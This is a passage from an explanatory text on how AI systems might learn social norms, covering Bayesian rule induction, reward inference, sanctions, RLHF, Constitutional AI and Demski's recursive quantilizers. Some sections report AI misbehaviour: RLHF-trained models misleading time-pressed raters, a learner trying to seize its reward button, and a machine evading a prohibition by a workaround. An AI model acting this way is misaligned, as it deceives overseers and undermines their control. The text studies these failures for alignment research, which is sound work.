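If the observer knows nothing about a customer's tastes, the chance that she returns her tray is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75 under a norm, and 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26 without one. Each returned tray therefore favours the norm by about 2.9 to 1. An observer who starts by thinking a norm is 20% likely will think it 42% likely after one customer returns her tray, 68% after two do and 86% after three.

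Watching the same customer return three trays raises the probability of the norm to only 43%, because a fondness for tidying would explain all three. Three different customers would be stronger evidence, because they are less likely to all share that fondness. A single returned tray favours the norm by 7 to 1 if the customer is plainly late for a train and doesn't want to cross the room, but it is almost no evidence if she is known to enjoy tidying.

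The calculation assumes that customers' tastes are independent. If the cafeteria refunds a deposit on each tray, everybody has the same selfish reason to return their tray, and the observer will wrongly infer a norm.

Tan and Ong tested their approach on 200 adults in the United States, using two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table and Casey, who is watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy may object. On average, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the breach, and more likely again after an objection. Tan and Ong set up several models using some participants' estimates of how norms and desires affect people, then compared the models' conclusions with other participants' judgements.

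| What the model includes | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and desires, with norms also shaping desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The litter story supports the idea that people reason about both causes, but the tray story doesn't, since the model with desires alone did equally well. Many participants were already sure that both norms existed, so the stories could do little to persuade them. Each story also had only one person who could comply, so the experiment did not test whether people add up evidence from several strangers who do the same thing.

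### Sixty-eight candidate rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents an artificial agent that reasons in this way. It operates in a simulated world of orchards beside a river, adapted from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot simulator. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so some agents have to clean it. Each agent has a marked territory, but nothing physically stops the others from entering.

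The learner considers 68 possible rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining features of the world with various thresholds. Some are sensible, such as keeping off apples on other agents' land, and some are pointless, such as never moving while facing north. Many are near-duplicates, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30%, 35% or 40% dirty.

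Three experienced agents already follow five of the rules. Each has a different appearance that marks its role as cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". Some rules apply to everyone, while others depend on the role. For example, the cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The learner, which looks like an egalitarian, sees everything the others do. It initially gives each candidate rule a probability of 5% and obeys any rule whose probability reaches 95%.

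After each action, the learner calculates how probable that action would have been if a given rule were in force. To do this, it plans as if it were the other agent and applies the noisy-choice model. It then updates the rule's probability by Bayes' theorem. A simplified case shows how much an action changes that probability. An agent beside an apple on someone else's land can take the apple or walk past. The apple is worth 1 point, and an agent that breaks a prohibition loses 1 point.

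- **No rule:** taking the apple is better by 1 point, so the agent walks past with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27.
- **Rule:** the cost cancels the gain, so it walks past with probability 0.5.

Each apple left alone multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.5 / 0.27, or about 1.9, and each apple taken reduces them by about a third. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% requires multiplying the odds by 361, so the learner would need to see ten apples left alone and none taken.

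In the experiments, the learner learned most of the five rules within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps needed by *model-free* learners, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error without a model of the world. The comparison favours their agent because it had an accurate model of its surroundings and a list of candidate rules that included every correct one. It also had to do more computation at each step.

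The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. In the table, *recall* is the share of the five real rules that it accepted, and *precision* is the share of its accepted rules that were real.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five rules but had accepted roughly 13 in all. More observation made this worse, and Oldenburg and Tan found two main reasons. One is that the learner judged each rule separately. An agent that cleans the river at 30% dirt also appears to obey a rule to clean it at 40%, and the learner did not account for the first rule making the second unnecessary. Such mistakes are mostly harmless, since anyone who cleans at 30% also satisfies the 40% rule.

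The other reason is that some situations never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner sometimes inferred that moving was forbidden above that level. If the cleaner fell ill, an agent that followed this rule would stand still just when somebody needed to walk to the river.

The learner made the opposite error with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, giving this rule an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to chase a cleaner who was busy elsewhere, and it often failed. The learner tended to take these failures as evidence that the rule didn't exist. Oldenburg and Tan point out that many human obligations are hard to fulfil but remain in force. Their agent's error model allows for others choosing badly, but it doesn't distinguish well enough between a farmer who tries to pay and can't,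 and one who has no duty to pay.

### How a shared assumption sustains a rule

The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the rules. This is false in a group of learners, but it means each agent doesn't have to work out what all the others believe. The assumption can also make a belief come true. An agent that suspects a rule exists will sometimes follow it. The others take this as evidence for the rule and follow it more often, which confirms the first agent's suspicion.

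Oldenburg and Tan tested whether rules could outlive the agents that knew them, using groups of six with two agents in each role. When an agent died, a newcomer who did not know the rules replaced it. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, because each newcomer could watch five others obeying it. The obligations died out, and even lives of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which gave newcomers even less to observe.

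Three learners who started with no rules also came to agree on some. Many of these were useless, such as not moving while facing east. Another was not to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, which the lone learner in the first experiment had wrongly thought was a rule among the experienced agents. This time the group had adopted it. As with Simon's signing, an observer could not tell from consistent behaviour alone whether the group had the rule or a learner had inferred it by mistake.

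These may not be norms. No agent in the experiments criticised or punished another. The agents complied because Oldenburg and Tan had built them to dislike breaking any rule they believed in, so the results show how a group whose members already want to follow its rules might come to share a belief about what those rules are.

### Rules compared with rewards

An agent could instead infer a reward function from what it sees, as in IRL. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that rewards cannot express some norms. They describe a robot that should care for a sick person only if the person's most recent signal was to consent. At each step, the person has a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, so the robot has to remember the last signal until the next one.

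Kasenberg and colleagues gave a program the norm, had it demonstrate the correct behaviour, and applied Ng and Russell's approach to the demonstrations. In each of 500 trials, the robot that learned from the inferred rewards did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps, roughly as often as if it had tossed a coin.

They blame the missing memory, since the robot's record of its situation did not include the person's current wishes. But the record did include whether the robot had given care on the previous step, so a robot that repeated its last action until a new signal arrived would have been right every time after the first signal. The problem seems to be that the program could infer rewards only for situations, not for actions within them. In this task, an action's results don't depend on the situation in which the robot takes it, so any such reward makes the same action best in every situation.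 A program that could also reward actions could have represented the correct behaviour.

An earlier paper supports the general argument better. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an abstract example that can be pictured as a waiter in a corridor between a kitchen and a dining room. He must go on to the dining room if he came from the kitchen, and return to the kitchen if he came from the dining room. The corridor looks the same either way, so no reward that depends only on where he is and what he does there can make him alternate. If the reward favours the dining room, he will move between the corridor and the dining room and never fetch another dish.

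Designers could record where he came from, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that they can't know which facts about the past to record unless they already know the norm. If they recorded everything, the agent would never be in the same situation twice and would have nothing to generalise from. Kasenberg and colleagues' method infers a rule together with the memory needed to follow it. It writes candidate rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for sequences of events with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". It then measures how badly the observed behaviour breaks each rule by counting the moments that would have to be deleted for the rest to comply, with later moments counting for less.

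A good candidate rule is short, and the demonstrators break it much less than an agent acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour excludes rules that anybody would satisfy without trying. Counting deleted moments also lets the method tolerate an occasional lapse, whereas Goodenough reworded each rule until no known case contradicted it.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested this method on agents that had no norms and pursued random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. They did not test it on the consent task, because the search would have taken too long. Over 50 trials on the grid, agents that followed the inferred rules often collected almost as much reward as the agents they had watched. Inferring rules can therefore work tolerably well even when the observed agents follow none, but no experiment in the paper ran both methods on the same problem.

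Explicit rules have the clearest advantage when the right act depends on what happened earlier. They also help when a description the agent already has fits a new situation. Arnold and colleagues note that nobody should have to stab someone to learn that it is forbidden, and a rule against stabbing covers people the learner has never met. A reward function can generalise in the same way if it scores the right features, so this benefit comes largely from the description. If the description omits something that matters, a rule generalises badly. For example, an agent that has learned "stop at red", with no term for a broken signal, will wait indefinitely at a light stuck on red.

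### What sanctions add

The learner could correct its mistake about the farmer by watching how people respond to failure. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the Turkana, herders in north-western Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana participants about a warrior who had contributed little to a raid, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let him marry their daughter. Participants were more willing to do these things if he had been a coward than if he had lacked skill.

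A learner who saw only the raid would count both men as failures. The reactions show that the norm requires warriors to try, so the unskilled man has not broken it. Similarly, if agents scolded a farmer who ignored the cleaner but not one who chased the cleaner and missed, the learner would have evidence for the duty to pay even though payment was rare.

The learner does not have to be the person punished, or even to be present. Leibo and colleagues count gossip as a sanction, since someone who hears neighbours condemning an absent man learns what they disapprove of. But the learner has to recognise disapproval, and people express it differently in different places, so a machine that recognised only shouting would miss subtler hints. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit in northern Canada, missed repeated hints that she should not display her emotions in public, and understood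 only after her hosts used stronger and stronger sanctions.

Oldenburg and Tan agree that a sanction provides both evidence of a norm and a motive for obeying it. They left sanctions out partly because designers can often give a machine the motive directly. Their results suggest that the evidence is harder to do without than the motive.

### Rules with no obvious point

Sanctions are also useful when a rule has no visible benefit. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules, which directly benefit someone other than the person following them, from what they call *silly rules*, which don't. A speed limit is important in this sense and a dress code is silly, though silly rules may matter a great deal to the people who follow them.

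Their main example comes from ethnographers' work among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips but used only nine arrows, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer an arrow's purpose might skip the smoking and use any feathers it could find.

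The Awá would probably object, since they mocked a man who made much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The ethnographers regarded his arrows as a sign that he was losing his Awá identity. One man's treatment is limited evidence, and he was also the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village, so the others may have mocked him for other reasons. But the Awá also associate bright feathers with women's work and the world of spirits, which makes it more plausible that the feathers were part of the offence.

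Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people find out whether their neighbours enforce rules at all. In their simulations, groups of 100 members depend on bystanders to punish wrongdoing. When an important rule is at stake, a potential victim gains 1 point if the bystander is someone who punishes and loses 1 if not, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. When a silly rule is at stake, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is someone who punishes. Members who lose confidence that enough others punish can leave the group.

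Suppose that 60% of members punish rule-breakers, but an upheaval has left everyone unsure of this. In the model, seeing one bystander who doesn't punish lowers a shaken member's estimate from 60% to 40%, whereas a confident member's estimate falls only to 59%. The shaken member may therefore leave a group that is worth staying in. If nine rules in ten are silly, she has about ten encounters for every one that involves an important rule, so she can watch many bystanders at little risk before she decides.

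When members gave up little to signal that they were willing to punish, about three-quarters of the groups with this many silly rules survived 250 important encounters per member, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members punished and belonging did more harm than good, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which benefited their members. But if everybody was already confident, the extra rules were only a burden, and where members gave up a lot to signal, the rules could destroy the group.

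These results depend on the assumption that a member who punishes one kind of offence punishes every kind. In a real village, people who are strict about feathers may ignore theft, and scolding over feathers would then be a poor guide to whether anyone will stop a thief.

Sanctions can show a machine that a rule exists without showing how much it matters. A machine that treats all enforced rules alike may break an important rule to follow a silly one when it can't follow both. It may also expect dress codes to be as similar from country to country as rules against dangerous driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether machines should help enforce silly rules. If large numbers of self-driving cars ignored minor road courtesies, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about the rules.

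### A norm as a pattern of sanctioning

Leibo and colleagues treat sanctions as part of what makes an act normative, not only as evidence of a norm. In their theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, if all of someone's memories of people saying "hello" were replaced with memories of people saying "duck duck duck", that person would start greeting others that way. An act is normative if a society-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. This goes further than Westra and Andrews's account of a socially maintained pattern, because precedent must also explain the sanctioning.

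The definition covers Hart's example of a man who avoids military service and has bribed the police. He will escape punishment, but under the definition he is still breaking a norm, because people generally condemn those who avoid service. The definition also covers norms that nobody can state. People notice when someone stands too close in conversation, but they would give different answers if asked for the correct distance.

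The theory challenges realism because, if it is right, there is no fact about what the norm is beyond how people sanction one another and why they keep doing so. That would mean a whole society could never sanction the wrong acts by its own standard. In the town whose printed table gave 68 + 57 as 115, teachers corrected children who said 125, so on this theory the norm was to say 115.

A realist can answer that the townspeople also let a careful count overrule a table. Leibo and colleagues could treat deference to counting as another convention. But then the town had two conventions that gave different answers, and the definition does not say which was the real standard. They accept such conflicts, as on a road where the legal limit is 65 miles an hour and other drivers expect 75. That seems right for the road, where both expectations influence drivers, but less satisfactory for the table,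 which the townspeople threw away as wrong.

The definition also relies on a judgement about which acts are alike, because a pattern of sanctioning continues only if people treat new cases as the same kind as the old ones. Leibo and colleagues' formal definitions group acts and situations that are sufficiently similar in meaning, and take that similarity as given. Their theory, like Westra and Andrews's account, therefore faces Kripke's problem of finite data, so a record of past sanctions cannot be the whole norm. This doesn't show that a norm is something beyond the sanctioning.

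### Following norms that change, and norms that are bad

Teaching machines norms has practical advantages over teaching them people's values. People find it hard to say what they value, yet even young children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Many norms only prohibit things, and much of the danger from a powerful machine comes from its not having learned what is prohibited. Somebody who hires a cleaner doesn't write "do not break the vases" into the contract, because both sides rely on norms they already share. A machine that stayed within such limits would also leave people to decide which goals to pursue.

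A fixed list of norms would not be enough for a machine that pursues its own goals. If it were forbidden to open people's letters, it might find a way to read them through the envelope. The community would soon object to that too, but it would have to keep up with each new workaround, and the machine would have to learn which ones the community had come to reject.

In *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025), who helped to develop the theory of silly rules, argues more broadly for machines that follow changing norms. She criticises the practice of extracting preferences from individuals and building them into a model. She also doubts that a written constitution is enough, since phrases such as "due process" mean little without courts or other institutions to settle what they require. She sees norms as the outcome of continuing argument about what is acceptable, from talk around a fire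 to the judgments of a supreme court. She wants machines to have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept.

Hadfield argues that such a machine should pay particular attention to what people punish and to whatever source they consult before punishing. In August 2025, her laboratory was testing whether agents based on language models adapted better to a new group when prompted to attend to punishment and institutions. The laboratory was also studying whether the agents could detect silly rules, which they could not guess from what would be useful. In a third project, simulated agents had access to an "altar", an authoritative source that each knew the others would consult.

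Normative competence would not protect anyone from a community with bad norms. Arnold and colleagues describe a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent learns by imitating a shoplifter. A trinket costs $30 but is worth $60 to the shoplifter, and the penalty for being caught is equivalent to losing $100. Stealing is then more profitable than buying whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%, and a machine that infers rewards from the thief's behaviour will learn to steal. Paying attention to sanctions could help here, because people who catch shoplifters condemn them, but it does not help if the community approves of the wrongdoing.

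In a slave-owning town, a machine that correctly predicted what its neighbours would punish would return runaways to their owners. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that agents built to dislike breaking norms can help to keep harmful ones in place. Such agents could also sustain norms that hardly anyone supports. If passengers queue only because each believes the others insist on it, a machine that queues and scolds those who don't will look like another person who insists. Many such machines could keep the queue going even after every human passenger had privately stopped supporting it.

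Argument, which Hadfield emphasizes, may be a partial remedy, since people also change their norms by giving one another reasons. A machine could predict what a community will punish and still tell its members that they are wrong, but it would need some basis for criticism besides that prediction. It might find one in the community's other commitments, as the townspeople did when they counted the coins, though those commitments may be no better.

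## Language models: copying what people write or learning what is correct

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of human writing. This collection contains a great deal of evidence about norms, because people write down rules, complain about their neighbours and correct one another's spelling. It also contains spelling mistakes, jokes, lies and fiction. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) used language models as his example of systems that copy behaviour without learning what is correct. Models now go through further kinds of training, and researchers have compared their predictions about social norms with people's own judgements, which provides some evidence on whether Demski's description still applies.

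### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss depends only on which word the writer used, regardless of whether it was correct.

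Suppose that where English requires "I should have", writers put "have" 90% of the time and "of" the other 10%. If a model gives "have" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is smallest, at 0.325, when q is 0.9. A model that gave "have" a probability of 99% would write better English, but its average loss would be 0.470. Training therefore penalises a model for making fewer mistakes than the people it learns from. The loss also counts non-serious acts in the same way as serious ones, so a promise in a play adds to it just as a promise in a letter does.

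The model can still learn a lot about where mistakes occur. Suppose half the texts are edited prose, in which writers put "should of" for "should have" 1% of the time, and half are forum posts, in which they do so 20% of the time. Before there is any evidence of which kind a text is, the best prediction for "of" in these cases is 10.5%. After one "should of", the odds are 20 to 1 that the text is a forum post, and the best prediction rises to about 19%. To predict this well, a model has to learn the difference between careful and careless writing, but the loss treats them as two styles and does not favour either.

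How a program chooses words from these probabilities also affects how many mistakes it makes. If it always takes the most probable word, it will write "have" every time and make fewer mistakes than its sources, much as Simon signed more regularly than his parents. Like Simon, it will also adopt any mistake that most of its sources make.

### What ratings and written principles change

Developers then train the model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this method arose for tasks where it is hard to design a reward function, and that human preferences are what it tries to model. In the usual version, raters compare two answers to the same request. A separate *reward model* learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices, generally by the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. The language model then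 learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what it would have written before. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(score / λ).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives a popular misconception the other 90%. Raters prefer the correct answer in nine comparisons out of ten, which implies a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. The trained model then gives the correct answer 50% of the time with λ = 1, and 90% of the time with λ = 0.5. The result is a compromise between how often people write something and how strongly raters favour it.

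Ratings, like the reprimands at the red light, give some evidence of what people approve of. But a rater's choice is behaviour too, and raters get tired, hurry and believe things that are false. If they press the wrong button at random 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) instead of 90%. The score gap shrinks to about 1.05, and with λ = 1 the model gives the correct answer 24% of the time instead of 50%. Random slips like these weaken the effect of training without reversing it, but if most raters share the misconception, training will make the model repeat it more often.

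Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, which was too little time to check everything. Training on feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The time limit made the raters' job harder, but a developer who needs many thousands of ratings also has to limit the time spent on each.

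Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback with a model of what the raters believe. Suppose a rater prefers a program that hides its error messages to one that displays them, because they think a clean screen means the program works. With such a model, the developer can interpret this as a preference for working programs rather than for hidden errors. Evans and colleagues similarly allowed for a traveller not knowing that a noodle shop was closed. The developer still has to find out what raters believe, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the ratings alone can't separate their beliefs from their goals.

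Developers can also put their standards in writing. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its answers according to a list of principles. The model then took the place of human raters, using the principles to compare pairs of answers. This replaces thousands of quick choices by raters with wording that a few people have thought about. But the model has to apply words such as "harmful" to cases that nobody discussed, and it learned those words from the same mixed collection of texts.

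### Learning when no feedback is certain

Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wanted a theory of how to learn from such unreliable teachers. He describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, so they need not maximise any set of values. People can learn much about a norm from what others commonly do, how they judge particular acts and what rules they can state, but each of these can be wrong. Native speakers are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, and they can't state all the rules they follow, yet nearly every child learns the language. Demski takes this to show that people can learn what is correct without a *gold standard*, a measure reliable enough to treat as the truth.

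A learner in this position needs a way to take in feedback without accepting it completely, and Demski considers two methods from probability theory. In a *Jeffrey update*, the teacher says what probability the learner should end up with. With *virtual evidence*, the teacher says only how strongly the feedback counts. Suppose a teacher is fairly sure that a sentence is grammatical. If the learner starts at 50%, a Jeffrey update to 80% and virtual evidence of 4 to 1 have the same effect. If the learner already has good reasons to be 90% sure, the Jeffrey update lowers its confidence to 80% even though the teacher also thinks the sentence is grammatical, while the virtual evidence raises it to 97%. Demski prefers virtual evidence partly because the teacher doesn't have to decide where the learner should end up.

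Neither method shows the learner what the feedback means. People who call something "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. A teacher's labels may be less reliable just before lunch. A grammar book's categories may not fit the language, though its examples are still informative. Demski therefore wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, so that a learner can revise its interpretation of a comment once it understands the person better.

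He also wants people to be able to criticise how the learner reached an answer, which he calls *process-level feedback*. Suppose a machine receives points when somebody presses a button. It could hypothesise that points come from doing what the person values, or that they come from the button being pressed. The button hypothesis predicts the points better because it also covers the times when the person presses by mistake. A learner that optimises only for accurate prediction will adopt it, and may then try to take control of the button. Giving more points won't correct the learner, but a teacher who could inspect its reasoning could reject that hypothesis.

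Ordinary Bayesian learning handles such criticism badly. Suppose a learner has 100 equally probable hypotheses, ten of which share a dangerous flaw, and a teacher rules out one of the ten. The learner spreads the lost probability over the other 99, so the probability of each of the nine remaining flawed hypotheses rises from 1% to about 1.01%. A person would want the learner to lower the probability of all nine. A supervising component could learn to recognise the flaw, but it would also make mistakes and need a supervisor of its own. Demski wants criticism to apply to every part of the system, including the part that responds to criticism.

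*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), a later post by Demski, presents these demands as ways to recover from human error. An engineer who writes down a scoring rule usually means it as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine treats it as exact. Having the machine learn the rule helps, but the engineer can also make mistakes in specifying how it should learn. If the machine learns how to learn, the same problem recurs one level up. Demski proposes a system that learns at all the levels together and uses what it learns at one level to improve others.

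### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a design to show that these demands weren't impossible. It uses *quantilizers*, programs that deliberately optimise only a little. A quantilizer takes possible outputs from a source whose outputs are often mediocre but seldom disastrous, ranks them by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If one output in 10,000 would be a disaster and q is 1%, the chance of picking a disaster is at most 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%, even if the score ranks every disaster at the top. With such a score, a program that always took the highest-scoring output would choose a disaster every time.

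In the recursive design, each output is a package containing an answer to the user's question and a proposed score, source of outputs and fraction. Three packages supply the three inputs to a quantilizer, which produces another package, and the process repeats until another round leaves the overall mix of packages unchanged. People can comment on an answer, on a way of scoring answers or on a way of judging scores. One system can learn from comments at every level because each comment is evidence for or against certain packages.

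Demski thought the design's biggest failing was that it did not allow feedback to be reinterpreted. Somebody has to translate each comment into evidence about packages, and that translation stays fixed even if the system later learns to understand people better. He also worried that harmful packages in the starting mix could select harmless-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappear from the mix, so that nobody could find and penalise them.

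*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), which Demski published about a month later, revises the design. People supply the first source of outputs and the first score, which takes their feedback literally. Later rounds can interpret the feedback more intelligently. Criticism of a stupid act therefore always affects the outcome, but the system can still infer that people meant something other than what they said. The more practical version weakens this protection because people add feedback during training, and a half-trained system might ignore that feedback if it were confident that they were mistaken.

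By then Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. A quantilizer's guarantee covers one round, but a recursive system has many. If each round carries a risk of up to 1%, the total risk over 100 rounds could be as high as 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits it. If every round halved the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). Demski suggested a requirement of this kind, but earlier packages would have to judge the risk of later ones, so a single bad judgement could remove the protection. His series *Pointing at Normativity* includes several later posts on feedback and meaning.

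### Is there a correct way to use language?

The proposal depends on there being something correct to learn. In a review on the Alignment Forum, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021) objected to the main example, arguing that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers differ in how they treat facts, and readers of different kinds of fiction accept different implausible things. People who set rules for language usually have a social or political aim, and children learn to speak without those rules. In their view, a system could at best do better than people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms.

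The objection counts against Demski's picture of better-than-human writing, which includes immaculate spelling. A novel narrated by a boy who has hardly been to school needs bad spelling, and a model that corrected it would be worse at writing novels. The objection is less damaging to the idea of correctness. A court judgment and a tabloid headline follow different conventions, but a child who says "goed" has made a mistake by the standards of both. A realist about norms can accept that there are many standards and that a competent speaker knows which one applies. The learner then has a larger task than Demski's example suggests, because it has to infer where each standard applies as well as what it requires.

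A commenter on the original post asked whether the problem was only that languages change, since the Académie française might be able to write adequate rules for a French that stayed the same. Demski replied that the problem would remain even if English stopped changing today, because statistics would still represent the rules imperfectly and speakers would still be unable to state all of them. He agreed that if people kept revising their opinions about usage, this would lead to something very like the evolution of the language.

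The reviewers also criticised the endless levels. They asked what would provide feedback on how the learner applies its preference for simplicity if it uses that preference at every level. They saw no guarantee that different systems examining themselves would reach the same conclusions about norms, but they accepted that a research agenda may leave such problems open.

Demski had already defended the levels in the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning people's biases, doubted that people could give useful feedback at more than a few levels. Demski answered that the system had to be able to accept feedback at any level but did not require it. A lesson about not manipulating people, for example, should carry over to levels that nobody had commented on. Shah asked whether Demski would be content with five levels if people turned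 out to have nothing sensible to say about the sixth. Demski replied that it would depend on the reason, and that in some scenarios this would significantly change his mind. But if people simply couldn't keep so many levels in mind, he would want the system to work out what they would have said with better memories.

Shah and Demski disagreed more deeply about how sophisticated the training has to be. Shah thought that a crude rule for interpreting feedback, such as the noisy-choice model, could still produce a system that interpreted people's instructions sensibly. Demski objected that the noisy-choice model treats the most common act as the best one, which goes badly wrong where errors are more common than correct acts. Today's language models partly support Shah's view, since they cope well with vague and badly worded requests although much of their training used simple comparisons. But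 in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers, and a fixed rule that treated approval as success rewarded the model for misleading them, which partly supports Demski's objection.

### Preferences or standards

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of the earlier orchard experiments, wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) with Micah Carroll and colleagues. The paper argues that rating-based training has the wrong target as well as imperfect data, and criticises the assumption that a machine behaves well if it satisfies people's preferences. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, that some values can't be ranked on one scale, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that a machine should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant,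 and that everyone the machine affects should help negotiate those standards.

A reward model that uses a single scale cannot distinguish answers that are equally good from answers that are hard to compare. If raters split evenly between a tactful answer and a blunt one, the model gives both the same score. If the answers really were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a better example, should lead raters to prefer it. But a rater who finds tact and candour hard to compare may remain undecided even after the improvement.

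A role can also require someone to do what the person they are serving doesn't want. An anxious patient may prefer a doctor who promises a full recovery, and so may an outsider who rates the conversation, but the standard for doctors forbids the promise if it is false. As with the cafeteria customers, what people like can differ from what is correct, and asking raters which answer they prefer doesn't separate the two. It would be better to ask which answer a good doctor would give, but raters would still make mistakes, and somebody would have to decide whose view of a good doctor counted. Negotiated standards therefore change what the learner has to infer, but the problem of inferring it stays much the same.

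*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for working backwards from ratings to the principles behind them. A language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain why a rater chose one of them. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and checks how often each agrees with the raters' choices. The principles that agree most often form a short written constitution. As a test, a language model given only the constitution tries to reproduce the original choices.

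The test can't show that raters used those principles. Suppose that in a set of 100 comparisons the longer answer is always the more thorough one, and raters choose it 70 times. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer" then get the same score, as the three analyses of father, mother, son and daughter did. Distinguishing them would require comparisons in which the longer answer is padded with repetition and is not more thorough. If the raters favour length for its own sake, a successful reconstruction would describe their bias, not a standard they accept.

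But a written principle has one advantage over a score: raters can read it. If they see that their choices amount to "prefer the longer answer", they may say that they never meant this. Their objection is the kind of evidence Goodenough got when his hosts reacted to his blunders, and it could correct thousands of ratings at once. It also comes close to the reinterpretable feedback that Demski's own design lacked.

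### Predicting what people approve of

Demski wrote that the language model he was discussing, GPT, learned only by imitation and so should never exceed human performance. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) offers a loose test of this claim by comparing how close models and individual people came to the average judgement of how appropriate an act was, across 555 everyday scenarios. In its first study, GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In its second, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

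Part of this advantage may be statistical. People who rate an act by their own opinion will miss the average rating by however much their opinion differs from it. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a typical person will miss by about 1.6 points. A model that missed by 1 point would be more accurate than that person without understanding the norm any better. Combining the judgements of fallible informants has a similar effect, and a model that has learned from millions of writers has in a way already combined theirs. A model can therefore outperform the individuals it imitates, at least when the task is to state what they think on average.

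The result is still impressive as ethnography. The participants judged appropriateness, which is close to what Frake asked ethnographers to describe, and the models predicted those judgements better than almost any single informant would have. But the models were scored against the average judgement, so a mistake common to the whole group would have counted as correct. The models also tended to make the same errors as one another, so taking a vote among several models would not remove these errors.

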